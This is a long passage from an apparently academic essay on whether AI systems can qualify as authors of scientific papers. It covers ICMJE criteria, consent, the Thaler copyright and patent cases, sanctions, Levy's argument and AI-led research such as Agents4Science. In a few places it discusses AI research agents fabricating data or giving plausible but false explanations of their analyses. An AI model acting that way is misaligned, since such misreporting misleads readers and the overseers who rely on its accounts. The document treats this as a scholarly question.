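If Alston is right that asserting something includes being open to blame for it, nobody can establish that ChatGPT makes assertions just by watching it answer questions. One would first have to know whether it is open to blame, so the argument from assertion would depend on the answer to that question. If asserting does not include being open to blame, an AI system could make assertions without being accountable for them. Either way, the argument gives little independent support to the ban.

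### Consent

ICMJE's third criterion requires every author to approve the final version. Resnik and colleagues treat this approval as a form of consent, and say that valid consent must come from an autonomous moral agent who can make an informed choice based on her own values and preferences. If an AI agent replies "approved" when a scientist shows it a manuscript, it has not consented in this sense.

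But approval also has the more practical purpose of catching mistakes. A co-author who sees that a draft overstates her result can have it changed before publication. An AI agent might catch mistakes better than most people, because it could compare every number in the manuscript with the data it collected and withhold approval until they matched. Consent also probably does not require moral agency. A patient who cares only about himself can consent to an operation if he understands it and the choice reflects what he wants.

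A better question is whether an AI agent has preferences of its own. Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT can desire things. Even if it can, the scientist who wants an agent's approval may also control its preferences. If the agent refuses, she can change its instructions and ask again, or ask a fresh copy. If a surgeon could edit a patient's preferences before asking for his consent, the patient's "yes" would be worthless, however well he understood the operation. People also get their values from others, such as parents and teachers, but the person seeking their consent usually cannot quickly rewrite those values.

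If an independent organisation ran the agent and stopped the scientist from altering it, the agent's refusal would give the journal useful information. This arrangement might still fall short of consent, because consent also protects the person who gives it. A human researcher has an interest in keeping her name off a paper she thinks is wrong, and it is not clear that a present-day agent has any such interest.

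### Legal standing

COPE's two objections based on legal standing, about conflicts of interest and licences, are rather different. A declaration of interests gives readers information, which a human could supply. Readers should know, for example, if a drug company built the agent that analysed a trial of the company's own drug. An AI tool cannot sign a licence, because that is a legal act. But one author often handles the licence for the whole group, so it is hard to see why every author must be able to sign one.

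Some human authors have also been unable to own a copyright. In the nineteenth century, American law prevented many married women from owning property, including the copyright in their own books, but they were still the authors. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the main American appeal decision on whether a machine can be an author, cites an 1892 case in which the Supreme Court recognised the authorship of one such woman, Mrs Terhune.

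The Thaler case concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register it with the Copyright Office. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as its owner. The Office refused because no human had created the work, and the appeal court upheld the refusal.

The court considered what Congress meant by "author" in the Copyright Act of 1976, which does not define the word. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the Act provides for the author's widow, widower and children. Transferring a copyright requires a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. Machines have none of these features, and wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them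 as tools. The court did not treat any one feature as essential, so its discussion of Mrs Terhune does not contradict its argument. It held that the best reading of the Act as a whole requires an author to be human.

Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors under the work-for-hire rule. The court replied that the Act says only that an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee creates, so there must be a human author to begin with. It did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or whether Thaler himself was the author because he built and used the machine, an argument he had not raised in time.

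The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. It gave no reasons, and Morgan Lewis (2026) notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* that the Court could still take up the human-author rule in a later case. The rule may not matter much in practice, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that a person who uses AI can be the author of the result. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the requirement amounts to nominally treating the human who made, operated or used the system as the author.

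Other countries' laws also tie authorship to a human. Moruzzi explains that British law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work as its author. Italy added the word "human" to the first article of its copyright law in October 2025.

#### Inventors

Thaler has also tried to patent inventions that he credits to an AI system. The United States Patent Office rejected his applications, and in 2022 the federal appeal court for patents agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an inventor must be human. The Supreme Court would not review that decision either, according to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023.

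Bayindir and Danaher disagree in *Why we should recognize AI as an inventor* (2025). Inventing resembles scientific authorship more than painting does. Moruzzi explains that an inventor must traditionally have formed a definite idea of the working invention and must disclose it well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, whereas copyright requires very little understanding. A scientist who publishes a method must explain it in a similar way. But an inventor does not promise to investigate every later question about the invention. A court could therefore recognise an AI inventor without implying that an AI system can do what journals ask of authors.

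#### A rule about humans or about capacities

The human-author rule may look like prejudice in favour of our own species. Moruzzi argues that it is really a proxy for three capacities that copyright law cares about:

- **Intentional agency.** The author's intentions help explain why the result is the kind of work it is, such as a sonnet or a photograph.
- **Guided control.** The author directs how the work takes shape, although some details may be left to tools or assistants.
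- **Relational expression.** The work presents a point of view that others can attribute to the author, question and ask the author to defend.

Her main example is *Red Wall*, for which the artist Andy Goldsworthy covered a gallery wall with wet clay that cracked as it dried. A dry lakebed may have much the same pattern, but only Goldsworthy can explain why he chose that clay and that room. Moruzzi then imagines a robot that applies the clay and controls the humidity more precisely than Goldsworthy could. She does not count it as an author, because humans calibrate and supervise it. That reason would be weaker for a research agent that chose its own question and designed the experiment, though the agent would still need a point of view it could defend to others.

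If she is right, present AI systems fail because nobody has shown that they have all three capacities, and a system that did have them could qualify. Her account reconstructs the law's purpose, and judges do not have to apply it. The D.C. Circuit made being human a separate condition. It accepted that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives, and left them to Congress and the Copyright Office.

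A proxy can be a sensible rule even when it gets some cases wrong. A minimum voting age, for example, is a proxy for maturity. It excludes some mature fifteen-year-olds because testing everybody would be expensive and open to abuse. Journals could defend a ban on nonhuman authors in the same way, but the defence would weaken if many AI systems came to have the capacities the rule is meant to track.

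#### Making AI systems legal persons

The law could change to treat AI systems as legal persons. American courts have treated companies this way since the nineteenth century, and Resnik and colleagues expect that businesses may press for AI systems to have a similar status. Firms that sell or use AI agents want to avoid liability, and making the agent itself liable would help them do so. This is a reason to doubt that legal personhood would make anyone more accountable. If an agent with no money were the only party liable for a faulty drug study, an injured patient could win in court and receive no compensation.

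Resnik and colleagues also reply that a change in the law would not settle the ethical question. Apartheid was legal but wrong. Legal personhood also does not confer every legal role. Companies have had legal rights for more than 130 years and can own patents, but they cannot be inventors. A change in the law could therefore remove COPE's objection about licences fairly easily, but journals would then have to decide whether that objection was ever their reason for excluding AI systems.

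### Sanctions

Researchers who fabricate data may lose their jobs, their funding and the trust of their colleagues. Van Woudenberg and colleagues doubt that anything similar could work on ChatGPT. People blame one another partly to bring about guilt, shame, remorse or better behaviour. ChatGPT, they argue, cannot feel guilt or shame, and it cannot decide to change in response to criticism.

If an AI agent fabricates data, its developer can retrain it, which might work better than disgracing a researcher who then finds a job elsewhere. Floridi and Sanders suggested modifying, disconnecting or deleting artificial agents that do harm.

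For Resnik and colleagues, this would be a repair, like replacing a faulty fuel pump. The comparison is fair for deterrence. A researcher who is tempted to invent a result may stop because she imagines losing her career, so the penalty can deter her even if no one ever imposes it. Developers use rewards and penalties in training, in the sense that they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. This changes how the model behaves, but it does not obviously give the model anything to lose.

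It is also unclear what to penalise. Suppose a journal discovers in 2028 that an AI agent fabricated the results of a paper published in 2026. Thousands of laboratories have used identical copies of the agent, and the developer has since replaced it with a new version. Deleting the copy that did the work would achieve little if the other copies have the same fault. Banning the new version might penalise a system that would never have fabricated anything. Resnik and colleagues point out that updates and further training make it hard to say when one system has become another. Moruzzi raises the same difficulty for copyright, since the law would need a way to decide which system was the author.

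This makes it awkward to combine reform with answering questions. The developer should preserve the agent exactly as it was so that readers can question it about the research, but reforming the agent means changing it, and the changed system may no longer be able to explain what the old one did. A human author can usually do both. After a scandal she may become a more careful scientist, but she still remembers the work, and everyone agrees that she is the person who did it. An agent that remembered its history through each update would be more like her.

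A legislature might also give agents something to lose by requiring each one to hold a compensation fund, or a licence that a regulator could revoke. But if a company owned the agent, the company would bear the loss. The requirement could be a good way to make the company careful, but the company would then be the accountable party.

### Agents that answer questions and correct mistakes

Some of what journals want from an accountable author does not involve blame. Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), who edit bioethics and humanities journals, support the ban on AI authors. In *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, they accept that one could argue that AI has some aspects of accountability, such as being able to explain how an article came about, but they believe it lacks moral responsibility.

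An AI research agent could do more than explain. Suppose a statistician writes to ask how a paper dealt with missing data. The agent checks its records and replies within a minute. It then reruns the analysis by another method, finds that the main result disappears, and drafts a correction for the journal. A human author who had left research might never answer the letter. The agent has investigated and resolved the statistician's question, which is what ICMJE's fourth criterion is meant to ensure.

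An agent's explanations are useful only if they are true. Resnik and colleagues cite research which found that language models can reason in flawed and biased ways that are difficult to detect. They also cite a test of several research agents, which found that the agents could reach correct results without reasoning scientifically. An agent might therefore leave out three samples and give a plausible reason that was not the real one. People do this too. A record made during the work would be better evidence than an explanation that a person or an agent gave afterwards.

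The agent also depends on its owner to pay for it, preserve its memory and let it publish corrections that may embarrass the owner. A junior researcher may also face pressure to keep quiet, but she can refuse, or resign and write to the journal herself. If the owner can switch the agent off or tell it not to reply, the agent cannot guarantee that anyone's question will get an answer, so a promise from the owner would be more reliable than one from the agent.

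Whether such an agent would be partly accountable depends on whether Shoemaker or Smith is right. Shoemaker could say that the agent owes readers reasons even though punishing it would be pointless. Smith does not separate owing reasons from being open to criticism, and could say that the agent is either open to criticism or merely supplying information, as a database does. This distinction may not matter to the statistician, who wanted to know about the missing data.

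### What technology and law could change

The five reasons for thinking that AI systems cannot be accountable would not all respond to the same developments.

| Reason | Better technology | A change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral agents | Could overturn it if List's conditions are enough; might not if moral agency requires consciousness or guilt | Could not |
| Cannot assert | Could answer the objection that AI systems know nothing; could not by itself make them open to blame | Could impose legal obligations, but not moral ones |
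| Cannot consent | Could give a system stable preferences | Could stop an owner from overriding a refusal |
| No legal standing | Could not | Could overturn it |
| Beyond the reach of sanctions | Could give a system a lasting identity and memory | Could give it assets or a licence to lose |

Advances in technology might make AI systems moral agents without anyone being able to tell. Resnik and colleagues stress that the obstacle is partly that nobody knows how consciousness relates to the physical world. If accountability requires feeling guilt, engineers could build a system that feels it and still be unable to convince a journal that it does.

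One defence of the ban would be hard to overturn through changes in technology or law. Kaebnick and colleagues accept that AI may eventually write as well as human authors do, but they reserve authorship for full members of the moral community. They acknowledge that this may seem to settle the matter "by sheer stipulation". They answer that, besides generating publishable papers, their journals exist to foster a community of persons who think responsibly about ethical and social issues in health care and the biological sciences, and that authorship is a role in that community.

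The aim of maintaining a community of persons is a reasonable answer to the charge that the ban is arbitrary. A chess club may restrict its tournament to people even though computers play better chess. But this aim changes the argument for the ban, because editors could turn away an AI system even if it could answer every question about its work, correct every mistake and own property. They would have to reconsider only if people came to regard AI systems as persons, since Kaebnick and colleagues reserve moral responsibility for persons but do not say that all persons must be human.

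The answer also suits some journals better than others. Readers of a bioethics journal may well want to know what other people think about assisted dying, but someone who looks up a crystal structure mostly wants it to be correct.

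## Whether every author must be accountable

Even if no AI system can be accountable for a paper, AI systems could still be authors if some authors do not have to be accountable. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this is already the case. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), he agrees with COPE that chatbots cannot take responsibility for papers, but points out that a great many human co-authors cannot either, and that journals list them as authors anyway.

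### Levy's argument

Levy assumes that when COPE asks authors to take responsibility, it means answerability. Someone who is answerable for a paper is in a position to assert its conclusions and to stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If authors had to be answerable for the whole paper, nobody who lacked this ability could be an author.
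2. Many co-authors of scientific papers lack it, and for some papers nobody has it.
3. These co-authors are authors all the same.
4. Therefore authors do not have to be answerable for the whole paper.

The conclusion is narrower than Levy's title. It leaves open whether authors have to be answerable for their own part of a paper.

Levy supports the second step by describing how scientists divide their work. One person may think of a hypothesis, another may refine it, and others may collect, analyse or help to interpret the data. Usually one lead author, or a small group, can answer for the result. A co-author whose expertise is in data analysis may have little understanding of the hypothesis she helped to test. Levy doesn't estimate how many authors are in her position, but he says some publish in journals that belong to ICMJE.

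The fact that journals print these names is not enough to establish the third step. Journals also print the names of honorary authors, such as department heads who contributed nothing, and nobody concludes that contributing is optional. Resnik and colleagues make a similar point about a different objection, arguing that authorship rules have always been hard to enforce but that this never made honorary or ghost authorship acceptable. Levy therefore has to show that the co-authors he describes deserve to be listed as authors.

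His strongest example is a specialist who works at one site of a clinical trial spread over several countries. The trial may depend on expertise that nobody else in the group has, but because she is so specialized, she may be unable to comment usefully on the rest of the project, let alone vouch for it. If her colleagues left her off the byline, they would deny her credit for work that only she could do. The department head could not make the same complaint.

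### Research that nobody can vouch for

Levy's claim that some papers have no answerable author comes from work on radically collaborative research, which is so divided among specialists that no participant understands all of it. The philosopher Quill Kukla developed the idea while writing about scandals in which drug companies paid ghostwriters to draft papers that academics then signed. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, argues that ghostwriting extends what medical researchers already accept, because the large collaborative studies that medicine values most are "in an important sense unauthored". Most critics treated ghostwriting instead as a sharp break with the normal rules of authorship.

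Kukla cites a 2011 trial of the drug bevacizumab for ovarian cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,528 women from 11 countries to chemotherapy with or without the drug, and mainly measured how long the women lived before their cancer progressed. In a trial like this, doctors at each hospital judge whether a patient's cancer has progressed, and statisticians combine their reports. The statisticians usually cannot read a scan, and a doctor who can read one has not seen most of the patients and may not be able to check the statistics.

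Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Kukla argued in 2014 that researchers make value judgements throughout a study, and that these are hard for anyone to account for once they are scattered across a collaboration. Keeping good records, so that somebody could trace every figure back to its source, would therefore not fully solve this problem. For example, a doctor who is unsure whether a shadow on a scan is new growth may record it as progression because she thinks that missing a relapse would be worse than a false alarm, while a colleague abroad may prefer to wait for the next scan. Both decisions may be reasonable, and common definitions can narrow the difference without removing it. The published result combines many such decisions, and nobody chose the combination or can justify it as a whole.

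Particle physics has the longest bylines. *What's the Point of Authors?* (Habgood-Coote) describes a May 2015 paper from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that improved the measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. It listed 5,154 authors, drawn from the membership lists of two collaborations, and according to Habgood-Coote, many of them had not contributed to the research or the writing, or even read the paper. Bylines this long are recent. *How to counter undeserving authorship* (Eriksson, Godskesen and colleagues, 2018) counts only 17 papers with over 1,000 authors in 2010, but 140 a year later.

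The Higgs paper is weaker evidence for Levy than the cancer trial, though it is more spectacular. Physics collaborations often keep a standard author list and print it alphabetically on every paper. *The sum of it all* (2016) contrasts this practice with the close link between authorship and responsibility in medicine. A critic could say that the physicists are using the byline to list the collaboration's members, and that people who never read a paper should not be its authors. This objection is much harder to make about the specialist, because the cancer trial could not have been done without them.

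Another possible reply is that the team can answer for the paper even if no single member can. Habgood-Coote suggests that one function of a byline is to construct a collective speaker, which asserts the paper's claims and takes on the duty to defend or retract them. A radiologist would answer questions about the scans, for example, and a statistician would answer those about the statistics. This works well for many studies but not for all, because some sciences, as Levy notes, rely on models that developed over many years in ways nobody can now reconstruct. Even where the reply works, accepting it means conceding Levy's main point, because it requires the group to be answerable but not each author.

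Levy concludes from these facts that the rule about responsibility is mistaken or needs rethinking, whereas Kukla concludes that medicine has a serious problem, because doctors have to rely on research that nobody can properly answer for, and a procedural remedy is hard to find. If Kukla is right, it would be odd to relax the rule just because researchers so often cannot meet it.

### What the fourth criterion asks

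Levy's argument assumes that authors promise something they cannot deliver. Whether they do depends on what ICMJE means by being "accountable for all aspects of the work", and Levy presents a dilemma:

- **Vouching for the work.** If authors must themselves be able to answer for the accuracy and integrity of every part, the criterion excludes many people whom journals now accept as authors.
- **Having questions investigated.** If authors only need to be able to set up procedures for checking the work, the criterion is too easy to meet. A research coordinator who took no part in the science could probably do it better than the scientists.

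The point about the coordinator is weaker than it looks because ICMJE's criteria apply together, as Levy himself says. A coordinator who contributed nothing to the research would fail the contribution requirement, so the accountability criterion does not have to keep administrators off the byline by itself. Levy can still ask why journals should demand a service from every author if an outsider could provide it better.

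ICMJE's editors had answered much of this when they introduced the criterion. In *The New ICMJE Recommendations*, Rosenberg, Bauchner and colleagues (2013) acknowledge that most authors cannot take part in every aspect of a study. They say that an author stays accountable for the whole work by knowing who did what, not collaborating with people whose integrity or quality of work raises concerns, and helping to resolve any questions that arise.

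Even so, readers disagreed about what the criterion meant. Segerdahl (2018), who edits a research ethics blog at Uppsala University, describes three interpretations that the ethicists Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson found in it. It might make every author responsible for any fraud in the paper, even fraud they knew nothing about. It might require every author to help with an investigation once somebody suspects fraud. Or it might also require authors to raise suspicions while the research is under way. Helgesson and Eriksson thought the third interpretation the most ethically reasonable, and asked ICMJE to make it unmistakable in the next revision.

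A duty to raise suspicions during the research answers Levy's question about the coordinator well, because only someone inside the project can fulfil it. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2017) lists some signs that should prompt an author to act: a collaborator's results look too good to be true, a doctoral student produces more than the available time seems to allow, or an outcome the team planned to measure disappears from the draft. An administrator who arrives after publication has missed the chance to notice most of these signs.

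Helgesson and William Bülow defended a similar position in *Responsibility is an adequate requirement for authorship*, a reply to Levy published in the same journal in July 2024. They accept that in some studies nobody, not even the first author, can be responsible for the whole. In their view, an author is responsible for the part that she has the insight and competence to judge, and if she suspects a problem elsewhere, she has to draw attention to it and see that someone investigates. They think this is what the fourth criterion means on a reasonable reading, so Levy has refuted a stricter requirement, which ICMJE need not be imposing.

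This reading fits small teams much better than teams of thousands. Rosenberg and colleagues say that each author needs to understand the full scope of the work and trust her co-authors' ability and integrity. Nobody can judge the integrity of 5,153 colleagues, most of whom she has never met. But in a trial with a few dozen authors, the data analyst who barely understands the hypothesis could reasonably spend an afternoon learning it.

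The milder reading also makes part of the criterion easier for an AI system to meet. An AI research agent could record who did what and flag results that look too good, perhaps more reliably than a tired clinician. But it might still be unable to *agree* to be accountable, in the sense of taking on a duty. So the less expertise the criterion requires, the more the exclusion of AI systems depends on whether they can take on duties.

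### Authors who have died

Habgood-Coote notes that a significant number of the Higgs paper's authors had died by the time it appeared. Dead authors cannot answer questions, share data or correct anything, so they are in some ways a harder test of the accountability requirement than Levy's specialist, who could at least forward a reader's question to the right colleague.

Taken literally, ICMJE's criteria exclude some of these people. For example, an author who died before her colleagues finished the paper never approved the final version. Yet it would seem harsh to remove her name if she had done most of the work, particularly if she had meant to help finish the paper.

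A defender of the accountability requirement can say that it concerns a dead author as she was when she did the research. She may have agreed, while she was alive, to answer for the work, and she did not break that promise by dying. It still makes sense to ask whether her decisions were justified, which on Angela Smith's account is what makes someone answerable for them, though somebody else will have to work out the reply. If readers learn that she invented data, they will think less of her and start checking her other papers.

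This defence does not help AI systems if they have never been answerable for anything, but it changes the reason for excluding them. Suppose a developer permanently withdraws an AI agent a week after the agent's human colleagues submit a paper. The agent can then do nothing for the paper's readers, and neither could a physicist who died that same week. If the physicist may stay on the byline and the agent may not, the difference must lie in what each of them was when it did the work. The need for someone to answer letters after publication cannot explain the difference, because the surviving authors would have to do that in both cases.

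### Three possible rules

Levy thinks journals have three options. They could stop requiring accountability and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. They could strictly enforce the demanding reading of ICMJE's criteria. Or they could require each author to be accountable only for her own contribution. The options treat AI systems and human specialists differently.

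| Rule | AI systems | Human specialists | Papers that nobody can vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accountability required | Could be authors, and perhaps already should be | Remain authors | All substantial intellectual contributors are authors |
| Accountability for the whole paper | Cannot be authors | Many lose authorship | Have no authors |
| Accountability for one's own part | Cannot be authors unless they can take responsibility for a part | Remain authors | Each author answers for a part |

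Levy believes journals already do without accountability in practice, and dropping the requirement would make that official. His example of an AI contribution is a language model that raises objections to a paper's argument and suggests replies, which would earn a human co-authorship in some fields. In an earlier blog post, *AI Authorship*, he went further and held that journals should recognise AI contributions as authorship, though papers should have some human authors.

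Strictly enforcing the accountability requirement would mean that an author must understand a paper's overall contribution and enough of each component to vouch for it. Levy suggests that journals could create a lesser category, "authorship-lite", for people who contributed a great deal but cannot meet this standard. He sees some merit in the idea, but much of the most important research would then have no authors, and authorship might come to matter less. He wonders whether that would be so bad, since accountability may now be a matter for the scientific community as a whole.

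Requiring accountability for one's own part would change the least and has gained the most support. The Council of Science Editors used similar wording before ChatGPT existed. Its guidance, as Helgesson and Eriksson report, made each author accountable for the parts of the work that he or she had done. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) recommend something close to it in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*. They say that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for all aspects of the work, and recommend that every author answer for her own contribution and at least one be responsible for the quality and integrity of the whole. The group of twelve includes people at PLOS, *JAMA* and *Nature*, as well as Mohammad Hosseini, who joined Resnik and Pennock later that year in arguing against AI authors.

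The addition about the whole paper matters because some errors do not belong to any one author's part. For example, two hospitals might each record patients' blood pressure "at the start of treatment", one before the first dose and the other an hour after. Both could follow their own protocols correctly and describe them accurately, but the combined figures would be misleading. If each author answered only for her own contribution, every author could truthfully say that she had made no mistake.

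Levy says that AI systems still cannot be authors, because they cannot take responsibility for their own intellectual contribution and so fail to meet even the local requirement, now or in the foreseeable future. He does not argue for this claim, having already accepted it from COPE. His proposal would therefore let human specialists remain authors while keeping the ban on AI authors, although his paper's title might suggest that he rejects the ban.

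In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) develops the local requirement. He says that a responsible author must have "authorial warrant" for the claims in her contribution, which means being able to understand, justify and defend them. A practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim. On his view, a generative model cannot understand, justify or defend claims, so it fails the requirement, and in any case it is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

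The first of these reasons is easier to dispute for a small contribution than for a whole paper. If an AI agent only chose and ran one statistical test, readers would need it to justify only that choice. It might explain the test's assumptions better than any of its human colleagues. Philosophers such as Cappelen and Dever think that it would also understand what it was explaining, though one can deny this. Mirończuk's other reason applies to contributions of any size, but it repeats the premise that AI systems cannot be responsible. A local requirement therefore removes Levy's objection about human authors, and the case against AI authors then depends entirely on that premise.

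### Someone or everyone

Resnik and colleagues reply to Levy that when problems arise with research, someone must be held morally responsible, and often legally responsible too. Other laboratories may be unable to reproduce a result, an analysis may turn out to be flawed, or readers may suspect that an image is fake. The damage can also spread well beyond science, for instance if a regulator approves a medical product based on unreliable data. If nobody had to answer for such failures, the public would have less reason to trust research.

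This is a convincing reason to want an accountable person behind every paper. But the case against AI authors needs more than that, because there are two different rules that might follow:

- Every paper must have at least one author who is accountable for it.
- Every author of a paper must be accountable for it.

Accountability rules out AI systems as authors only if every author must be accountable. If an immunologist and an AI agent were joint authors of a paper, the immunologist could reply to critics, share the data and face an inquiry. Resnik and colleagues say that a human contributor should take responsibility for the accuracy and validity of what an agent contributes, and the immunologist could do this whether or not the agent was listed as an author.

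Some philosophers think that one accountable person is enough. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that accountability for a paper's content comes from submitting it through a named guarantor, not from writing it, and that editors should judge the work and leave funders and promotion committees to investigate who deserves credit. Helgesson and Eriksson doubt that one person can be accountable for all the work in a large collaboration. Researchers collaborate for expertise they lack, so a guarantor often could not check her colleagues' work, and if she tried to check it all, few people would want to collaborate. They conclude that somebody must be responsible for how the parts of a study fit together, but that nobody should have to take full moral responsibility for what collaborators do.

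Their doubt suggests a reason to want more than one accountable author. If only the geneticist understands the sequencing, the geneticist has to answer for it. This argument shows that someone must be able to answer for each part of a paper, but not that every author must be able to answer for a part. A human who understood an agent's analysis well enough could be accountable for it, and the agent could still be on the byline.

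Deterrence might justify a stricter rule. If fraud by one author could damage all of them, researchers would choose their collaborators more carefully. Such a rule could affect many people. Helgesson and Eriksson cite a count in which the eight researchers with the most retractions had more than 320 co-authors on their problematic papers. But they reject holding all authors responsible for fraud, because it would punish innocent people and might discourage so much collaboration that science lost more than it gained. They would blame a co-author only if she took part in the misconduct, encouraged it, or knew or suspected and did nothing appropriate about it. In any case, a threat to all the authors would influence the scientists who decide to use an AI agent just as well if the agent were not an author.

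Kiermer and colleagues defend more directly the view that every author must be accountable. They hold that credit and accountability are inseparable, so anyone who accepts one accepts the other. This is a sensible response to people like those who co-authored papers with the fraudulent heart researcher John Darsee. An honorary author gains a line on her CV and risks very little. An AI agent has no CV, but its developer might well advertise papers that listed it as an author. If the developer did not have to answer for those papers, it would benefit at little risk, much as the honorary author does.

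The link between credit and accountability is partly a convention, however, and Habgood-Coote would separate the two. He argues that bylines serve several conflicting purposes and that no single status can serve them all. He would replace authors with contributors, who receive credit, and with a writer, a spokesperson and a guarantor, who take on various duties. His own paper names about forty contributors and gives the other three roles to him alone. He also thinks it is not obvious that only humans can receive credit, and mentions a 2010 publication that listed several bonobos as authors after an interview with them.

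Kiermer and colleagues object that researchers would lose by such a change, because nothing ensures that the committees that assess them would take account of contributors who are not authors. This is a serious concern for junior scientists, but not for AI agents, which do not need jobs. The same difference weakens the comparison that Levy's argument for AI authors depends on. Leaving the trial specialist off the byline would wrong her, which is a good reason to change a rule that excludes her. Leaving an agent off might mislead readers about who did the work, but it would not wrong the agent unless the agent has interests of its own.

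## When an AI agent does most of the research

Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives an AI agent a project, hears back two weeks later, revises the agent's draft and tells it to submit the paper. During those two weeks, the agent plans the study, searches outside databases and the laboratory's own records, directs other agents and robots, and hires a few people for physical jobs that the robots cannot do. People who debate AI authorship usually assume that a paper has at least one human author and ask whether the AI system can be an author too. In this case, it is not obvious that the scientist is an author either.

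### Applying the four criteria

| ICMJE criterion | The agent | The scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the idea, design, data, analysis or interpretation | Meets it | Doubtful: she assigned the project |
| Drafting the paper or reviewing it critically | Meets it: it wrote the draft | Meets it if her revisions dealt with the content and not just the wording |
| Approving the final version | Can reply "approved", but probably cannot consent | Meets it |
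| Agreeing to be accountable | Does not meet it, on ICMJE's view | Meets it |

The agent and the scientist together meet all four criteria, but ICMJE requires each author to meet all four alone, so the paper may have no eligible author. The agent did the research but cannot answer for it, and the scientist who can answer for it hardly took part. Resnik and colleagues take this "no eligible authors" problem from *Authorship schmauthorship*, a 2026 preprint by Earp, Guernon and Porsdam Mann.

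Whether the problem arises depends on what the scientist told the agent at the start, which the scenario leaves open. If she asked it to test her suspicion that a common gut bacterium weakens a diabetes drug, and specified the mice, the doses and the comparison, then the idea and much of the design were hers. If she instead asked it to find something publishable in ten years of stored samples, her role was closer to general supervision, which ICMJE says does not qualify someone for authorship. In that case, her later revisions would not qualify her either unless they changed the interpretation of the data.

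The people the agent hired may have a better claim to authorship than she does. Suppose one worker spent ten days collecting tissue samples. If this was a substantial contribution to gathering the data, ICMJE says the worker must get the chance to review the draft and approve the final version, and the worker could then agree to be accountable. The paper's only eligible author might be a temporary worker who barely understands what the study was about.

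Kiermer and colleagues think that authorship criteria are often too inflexible for people who gathered data or wrote code but did not draft or review the paper. Loosening the criteria for them would help the temporary worker but not the scientist, who reviewed the paper and did little of the research.

If the scientist names herself as sole author anyway, critics may accuse her of hiding who did the work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) describes letting a language model draft much of an article without clear disclosure as a form of ghost authorship. When editors discover a human ghost author, COPE suggests adding the missing name, but the article does not support crediting AI as a co-author. Resnik and colleagues object that calling an AI system a ghost author begs the question by presuming that the system has the same rights and responsibilities as a person. They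 may be right about the label, but readers who think the scientist ran the study are still mistaken.

In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output* (2026), the philosopher Shane Ryan discusses a scholar who simply submits a text that an AI system generated. Ryan says it is at least very misleading for her to list herself as its author, even if she is open about the source, because she did not do the research.

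### How close research has come to this

The best data come from the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (Agents4Science), held online in October 2025. The organizers told entrants that the AI agent should be "akin to a sole first author". Humans could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the agent had to write the code and text and make the figures. The conference also welcomed papers with no human input. It excluded papers that relied heavily on human laboratory work, so its data reveal little about experimental biology or chemistry.

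*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 papers and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

Entrants had to say how much of the work AI had done at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing.

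| Share of the work done by AI | Submitted papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| At least half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

The papers in the first row are the most likely to lack an eligible human author. The percentages imply that about 59 were submitted and 7 accepted, or roughly one in eight, compared with one in five of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input, but with only seven accepted papers the difference could be chance. The share of papers in which AI did at least half of every stage was nearly the same among submissions and accepted papers.

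Entrants estimated these shares themselves, and at a conference for AI-led research they had a reason to overstate the AI's share. Some also entered mainly to test a system. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), for example, says that its developers submitted their work to get feedback from the AI reviewers.

Humans tended to be more involved in the hypothesis and design than in the analysis and writing. ICMJE's first criterion covers these early stages, so many of the human co-authors could probably have qualified for authorship of an ordinary paper. It is more doubtful that they were ready to answer for their papers. In 142 of the 253 papers, about 56%, an automated check found at least one reference that it could not match to a real publication. A human co-author could have looked up such a reference in a minute.

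The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produced a paper that passed human review in 2025. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored well enough for acceptance. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. The developers had chosen the broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger batch, and workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference does. The developers withdrew the successful paper as planned, so nobody had to decide who should be listed as its authors.

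The developers of a similar system did publish, and they handled authorship in the usual way. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how they used the system to automate parts of a study on training neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation. They checked the results thoroughly, edited the manuscript and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, which accepted it for a main conference talk. They call the system a tool and say that the human authors remain responsible for the paper's methods and claims. ICMJE's criteria fit this case fairly well, because the humans did part of the research as well as approving it.

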